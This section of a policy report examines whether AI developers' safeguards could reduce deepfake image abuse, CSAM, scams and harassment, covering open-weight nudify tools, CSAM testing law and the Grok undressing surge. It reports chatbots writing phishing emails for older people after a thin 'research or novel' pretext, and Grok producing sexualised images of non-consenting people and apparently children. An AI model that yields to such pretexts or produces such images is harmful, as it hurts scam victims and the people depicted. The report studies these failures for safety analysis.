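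OpenAI's internal filter, Safety Reasoner, is a clearer case of shared use. It reviews content about both biology and self-harm. In each field, a small, fast classifier first picks out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then compares it with a detailed list of categories. Safety Reasoner also checks the output of OpenAI's image generator and its video generator, Sora 2, as it is produced, and blocks unsafe results. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power. Self-harm is not misuse like fraud or harassment, but it is a harm that people suffer now, and it received the same kind of protection as biology.

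OpenAI does not say which pictures the tool blocks, and it does not name fraud or harassment among its uses. Anyone can download the gpt-oss-safeguard models and use the method for those purposes, although the models handle only text. OpenAI developed them with the online-safety non-profit ROOST and tested early versions with Discord, a messaging service that deals with everyday abuse among its users. Whether the release reduced scams or harassment depends on the platforms that adopt the models.

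At OpenAI, methods for everyday harms helped to build the protection against weapons, which complicates the idea that weapons work produced tools that later helped other victims. OpenAI published a collection of examples for general content moderation in 2022, before any developer had a safety framework, and the small classifiers that now detect biology content resemble those in its general moderation service. Anthropic's work then made classifiers much harder to bypass and cheaper to run, and those improvements could also benefit a fraud filter.

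## Whether AI developers' safeguards could have reached today's abuse

A filter can only prevent misuse of the system it covers. Moving engineers from weapons safeguards to abuse could have spared many victims if most abuse images and scam messages come from the large developers' own products, but it would have spared few if most come from tools that no large developer runs, however good the filters became.

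How much abuse a filter prevents depends on how much of it passes through the developer's system, what share of that the filter catches, and how many of the people it blocks get the same result elsewhere. The invented figures below compare two groups that each make 1,000 abusive images a month.

| | Committed offenders with their own tools | Casual users of a popular chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Images made with the developer's system | 100 | 900 |
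| Images a 90% effective filter blocks | 90 | 810 |
| Blocked images that users then make elsewhere | 60 | 160 |
| Images prevented | 30 (3%) | 650 (65%) |

The filter is equally good in both columns. Almost all of the difference comes from where people make the images and how easily they can make them elsewhere.

### Intimate images made outside any filter

Many sexual deepfakes are made with open-weight image models that someone has fine-tuned on pictures of a particular person or kind of scene and then shared. These models run on the user's own computer, so the original developer never receives the request.

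*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery. It identifies 11 kinds, from training data and models to app stores, search engines, web hosts and payment companies. Model-sharing platforms have hosted almost 35,000 fine-tuned variants for making deepfakes. Most were sexual, and their descriptions signalled intent to use them without consent. The base models were mainly Stable Diffusion and Flux, which come from smaller companies that specialise in images, not from the developers with the strongest weapons safeguards.

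Most people who make these pictures do not need to train a model. A "nudify" app or website takes an ordinary photograph, such as a school yearbook picture, and returns a sexual version within minutes. A January 2026 investigation that Ding and colleagues cite found 55 apps capable of this in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times. One person can download several apps, and some people probably wanted them for other purposes, so the figure is not a count of abusers, but it suggests that the tools were easy to find.

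Ding and colleagues could not establish which models these apps use, because the apps do not disclose them, and they knew of no study on the question. This is a large gap in the evidence, because a big developer can detect abuse and close the account if an app pays for access to its model, but the developer of an open-weight model can do very little if an app runs an adapted version on a rented server. The technology magazine WIRED also found that people had used large developers' own chatbots, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, to alter photographs of women so that the women appeared in bikinis.

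Some large developers could have reached this abuse through their other businesses. An audit of 85 nudify websites found that Amazon or Cloudflare supplied hosting or content delivery to 62 of them, and that 53 let visitors sign in with a Google account. Google, which trains Gemini and publishes a safety framework for it, could have done more about these sites by withdrawing its sign-in service than by improving Gemini's filters. That work is the job of staff who enforce the rules for app stores and cloud customers, and there is little reason to think people hired to build pathogen classifiers would otherwise have done it.

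Action against these services has had mixed results. Apple and Google removed dozens of nudify apps after press coverage. Civitai, a model-sharing platform, banned models of real people in 2025, and users then uploaded more than 5,000 of its models to a rival platform, Hugging Face. But the best-known deepfake site, which had more than 650,000 users, lost its data and closed after a service provider cut it off in May 2025. Few laws yet require companies to act. Of the 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes that Ding and colleagues read, only five placed duties on technology companies, and the rest dealt with the individuals who make or share the images.

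### Why developers cannot test for CSAM in the usual way

Abuse images of children also come mostly from open-weight models, according to Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, a child-protection non-profit. They give no percentage. Their main argument is about the law, which stops developers from using many standard safety methods on this harm even in systems they run themselves. Mainly from the American point of view, they set out what each group may do:

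| | Hold CSAM | Use digital fingerprints of known images | Train a model on CSAM | Generate CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers | Generally no | Yes | Generally no | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Digital fingerprints, or hashes, let a company recognise copies of abuse images that the authorities already know about, but not images that a model has just made. A tester would normally find out whether a model will produce abuse images by prompting it to, which is illegal in the United States. Only the police are allowed to do everything in the table, and Kale and colleagues point out that the police may lack the money or technical skill to examine AI models.

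Anthropic trained its weapons classifiers partly on harmful answers that a model wrote for the purpose. A company that did the same with child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would be committing a crime. Kale and colleagues compare CSAM with malicious software, which developers may lawfully create and train on, and which leading laboratories do collect for that purpose. Part of the difference between the protections therefore comes from the law rather than from budgets. A company that moved its whole weapons team to child safety still could not use the team's most useful method.

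Developers instead report testing harmless stand-ins, known as proxies, or avoiding such tests altogether. Kale and colleagues used proxies to study whether a model can combine two concepts that appear only separately in its training data. For example, a generator might learn what children look like from family photographs and what sexual images look like from pictures of adults, then combine the two, even if its developer had removed every illegal image from the training data.

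Researchers tested whether image generators could combine two features that never appeared together in their training photographs. They trained the generators on 4,000 photographs of people with one hair colour and no glasses, plus between 64 and 4,000 photographs of people who wore glasses and had different hair. When the first group was blonde and the second had 750 people, about 0.1% of the generated pictures showed a blonde person in glasses. With 1,000 people in the second group, the rate was 1.5%.

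That experiment measured how often the combination appeared without steering. In a second experiment, with black hair, the researchers deliberately steered the model towards the combination, which then appeared in about 9% of pictures when the training data included only 64 people with glasses, and in 27% when it included 250. A developer who cleaned its data well enough to prevent accidental combinations might therefore still produce a model that a determined person could misuse.

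The results come from small pictures of faces and a modest model, and Kale and colleagues say researchers still need to learn how the threshold changes at larger scales. They also cite a separate study in which image generators could still depict children wearing glasses after researchers removed 94% of the pictures of children from the training data. Both experiments suggest that partial filtering is a weak defence. Filtering out one ingredient completely, most plausibly adult sexual images, would be stronger, but someone with an open-weight model can put it back by fine-tuning.

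The British government has tried to remove part of the legal obstacle. In November 2025 it proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce this material. Such testing would help most before release, when a developer can still change the model.

### Grok

In the Grok case of early 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, ran the model behind its Grok chatbot itself, received every request, and published the results on X, the social network it owned. Neither open-weight models nor the law on testing was the main obstacle to safeguards.

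In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok was already responding to requests on X to "remove her clothes". Late that year xAI gave Grok a feature that edited photographs on request, and people began asking it to undress women and children in pictures that others had posted. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature surged.

For the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok's X account in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

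Others made their own estimates of Grok's sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the research group AI Forensics, examined a sample from a slightly earlier period. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a one-day count by Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes.

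| Source of the count | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | About 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images with people in minimal attire | 53% |
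| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |

The totals differ partly because the definitions do. The Center included images of people in swimwear, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so its figure covers pictures that are not pornographic. None of the counts could establish whether the people pictured had consented, and some users may have asked for pictures of themselves. Even the lowest estimate is far larger than earlier collections. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

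The figures for children are less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could put that total between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would widen the range. Bouchaud found that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure includes 18-year-old adults and is not limited to sexualised images.

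X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it said that nobody could ask the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to let people make sexual images in private.

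### What xAI's framework covered

xAI's safety framework is dated 31 December 2025, the very day the surge began. Like the August 2025 version, in which xAI (2025) named malicious use and loss of control as its two major categories of risk, it dealt at length with weapons. xAI (2025) wrote that without safeguards its models could make it easier to develop CBRN or cyber weapons. Its most basic protection was to train models to decline requests that showed clear intent to commit crimes posing a risk of severe harm to others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, had already criticised xAI's framework as narrow in the risks it covered.

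xAI described its precautions against weapons of mass destruction while its chatbot was publicly generating images that undressed strangers. This is a strong example for critics, but the timing is more simply explained by California's SB 53, whose rules on catastrophic risk took effect the next day. The law required much of the document's content, whatever xAI did about images. In June 2026 xAI (2026) issued a successor that covered risks including cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, and allowed for others.

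Weapons work would explain the failure only if it had left xAI without the people or money to build a safeguard for images. X introduced its first limit eight days after the surge began and a stricter one a week later, so the company evidently could act quickly once it chose to. Testers could also have found the problem legally by asking Grok to undress consenting adult volunteers or invented people. The requests that worked were often as plain as "put her in a bikini".

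Commercial incentives are a more likely cause. On 6 January Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images. A focus on weapons may still have shaped what xAI's testers looked for before release, but only the company's internal records could show whether it did.

The case also shows how much convenience matters. Nudify apps already existed, but Grok was free, built into a network that people used every day, and posted the result where the victim and her friends would see it. Few of those who joined in would have learned to run an image model at home. Grok's users look much more like the second column of the invented table than the first, and a filter in December could have prevented a great deal of abuse. Some abuse would have continued, since Marsh found non-consensual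 sexual images on X well beyond those that Grok made, as he reports in *Sexualized images on X*, an article for AlgorithmWatch.

Regulators acted after the harm. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January. Several countries blocked Grok. In April NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from the App Store. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X handled their reports. By October 2026 Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law.

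Under this pressure the company, now called SpaceXAI, stopped users in Britain from viewing, generating or sharing pornography with the Grok app, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Reuters had found, according to the same report, that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the person had not consented. A filter would not have had to guess about consent in those exchanges.

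### Whether adoption is the bottleneck

AI companies, government institutes and academics met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They described the science of preventing child abuse material and other sexual image abuse as "comparatively mature". They thought protection was held back by a lack of common standards and adoption, and by the need for safeguards that people cannot easily remove from a model.

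Kale and colleagues reject a similar view. They list 15 unsolved technical problems, including how to stop models from combining separate concepts and how to make them resist harmful fine-tuning. They agree that filtering, testing and monitoring are familiar methods, but argue that legal limits on the material require some entirely new techniques.

The two positions are closer than they look, because the Singapore group's last condition concerns open-weight models, where Kale and colleagues also see the most urgent problems. The science for these models is not mature in any practical sense. The Singapore group called for better ways to remove dangerous abilities from them and warned against relying on prevention once a model is public. For services that a developer runs, the evidence favours the Singapore group's position. Grok needed a rule against a kind of request, and every large developer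 already knew how to write such a rule.

Published documentation is weak evidence for the same conclusion, because a company may have safeguards that it does not describe. Kale and colleagues looked for published safety documents for 14 popular image and video generators and found them for nine. Only two, for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2, covered CSAM. Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, had no such document. Regulation can also speed up the adoption of safeguards. In September 2026 Ofcom warned technology companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

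If the main problem on hosted services is getting companies to adopt safeguards, the growth of weapons research can't have harmed victims of image abuse much by drawing researchers away. It could still have harmed them by taking up the limited time of the managers who decide which safeguards to ship. The remaining opportunity for research is mostly in open-weight models, where a safeguard that survives fine-tuning might help against both kinds of misuse.

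### Scam messages and cloned voices

Ordinary chatbots can do a useful part of the work in fraud, unlike in image abuse. In September 2025 Reuters published a test its reporters ran with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies phishing. They asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI) to help write deceptive emails aimed at older people. Some refused at first but complied when the reporters offered a simple excuse, such as that the message was for research or a novel.

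The team then sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and about 11% clicked on a link. With so few people, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. Agreeing to take part in a study may also have made the volunteers more or less careful. The test did not measure whether anyone who clicked would have gone on to hand over money.

The chatbots' behaviour suggests that developers had not made some easy improvements. A dedicated classifier might have caught the requests that openly described a scam. But the test had no comparison group that received emails written by people, so it cannot show how much difference the chatbots made.

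A 2024 experiment by Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues did make that comparison. They sent 101 people phishing emails of several kinds. Ordinary mass phishing drew clicks from 12%, while emails that an AI system had researched and written drew clicks from 54%, the same rate as those by human experts. On this evidence, AI did not outperform skilled criminals, but it substantially helped unskilled ones by giving them similar results at a much lower cost.

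Whether blocking the chatbots would have removed that advantage depends on what else scammers could use. DeepSeek, one of the six in the Reuters test, offers open-weight models, so a scammer can avoid the company's filters. But former workers in South-East Asian scam compounds told Reuters they had routinely used ChatGPT, although other models were available. Like Grok's users, they seem to have chosen what was convenient. Much of what these workers need, such as translation or a friendly reply to a lonely person, would pass a filter because it looks innocent, so catching the workers would depend mainly on account records.

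The large developers have even less influence over scams that use a cloned voice or face. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering company, sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video meeting in which deepfakes impersonated his colleagues. A text chatbot's filter would not have stopped the impersonation. Voice-cloning products come mostly from smaller specialised companies. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, found in 2025 that four of the six products it assessed had no meaningful check that the speaker had agreed to the cloning. OpenAI, by contrast, limited its voice-cloning tool to a small group of partners in 2024 because of the risk of misuse.

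It is uncertain how much AI fraud depends on voice cloning. Victims may not know whether the voice on the telephone was synthetic, and Bengio and colleagues pointed out that there is limited data on how common AI-assisted scams are, so any division between text, voice and video is little better than a guess. If cloning accounts for a large share of the fraud, the developers with the strongest weapons safeguards could have prevented correspondingly little of it.

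### Harassment

The evidence on harassment is the thinnest, and most of it concerns images. Kale and colleagues cite a survey by Thorn in which one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 reported that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, which would be more than a million people in the United States. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 count of nearly 90 schools and 600 students affected around the world. The first figure is based on teenagers' survey answers and the second on known incidents, and the large gap between them shows that the true number is very uncertain.

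Figures on sexual extortion vary in the same way. In another Thorn study, 13% of American victims reported that the offender had used AI to make the material. In an Australian survey of young people, 41% of victims reported that someone had digitally altered the material. Material can be altered without AI, and victims may be unable to tell whether AI was used, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

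Grok again shows where a developer could have made a difference. It posted each picture in the same public thread as the original photograph, so a single request both created the image and humiliated the person shown. One woman who found such a picture of herself wrote on X, "I didn't give you my permission". Refusing the request would have prevented both the image and the harassment. A chatbot's maker cannot intervene when an abuser creates an image with a nudify app and sends it round a school.

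There is much less evidence about written harassment. Threats and insults take no skill to write, so a chatbot probably adds little to any one message, but it could help one person pose as a crowd by sending hundreds of messages in different styles. To count such cases, platforms would need to know which messages a model wrote, and victims usually cannot provide that information. OpenAI's test results for its open-weight model show room for improvement on threatening harassment, but they don't measure how many people that improvement would have spared.
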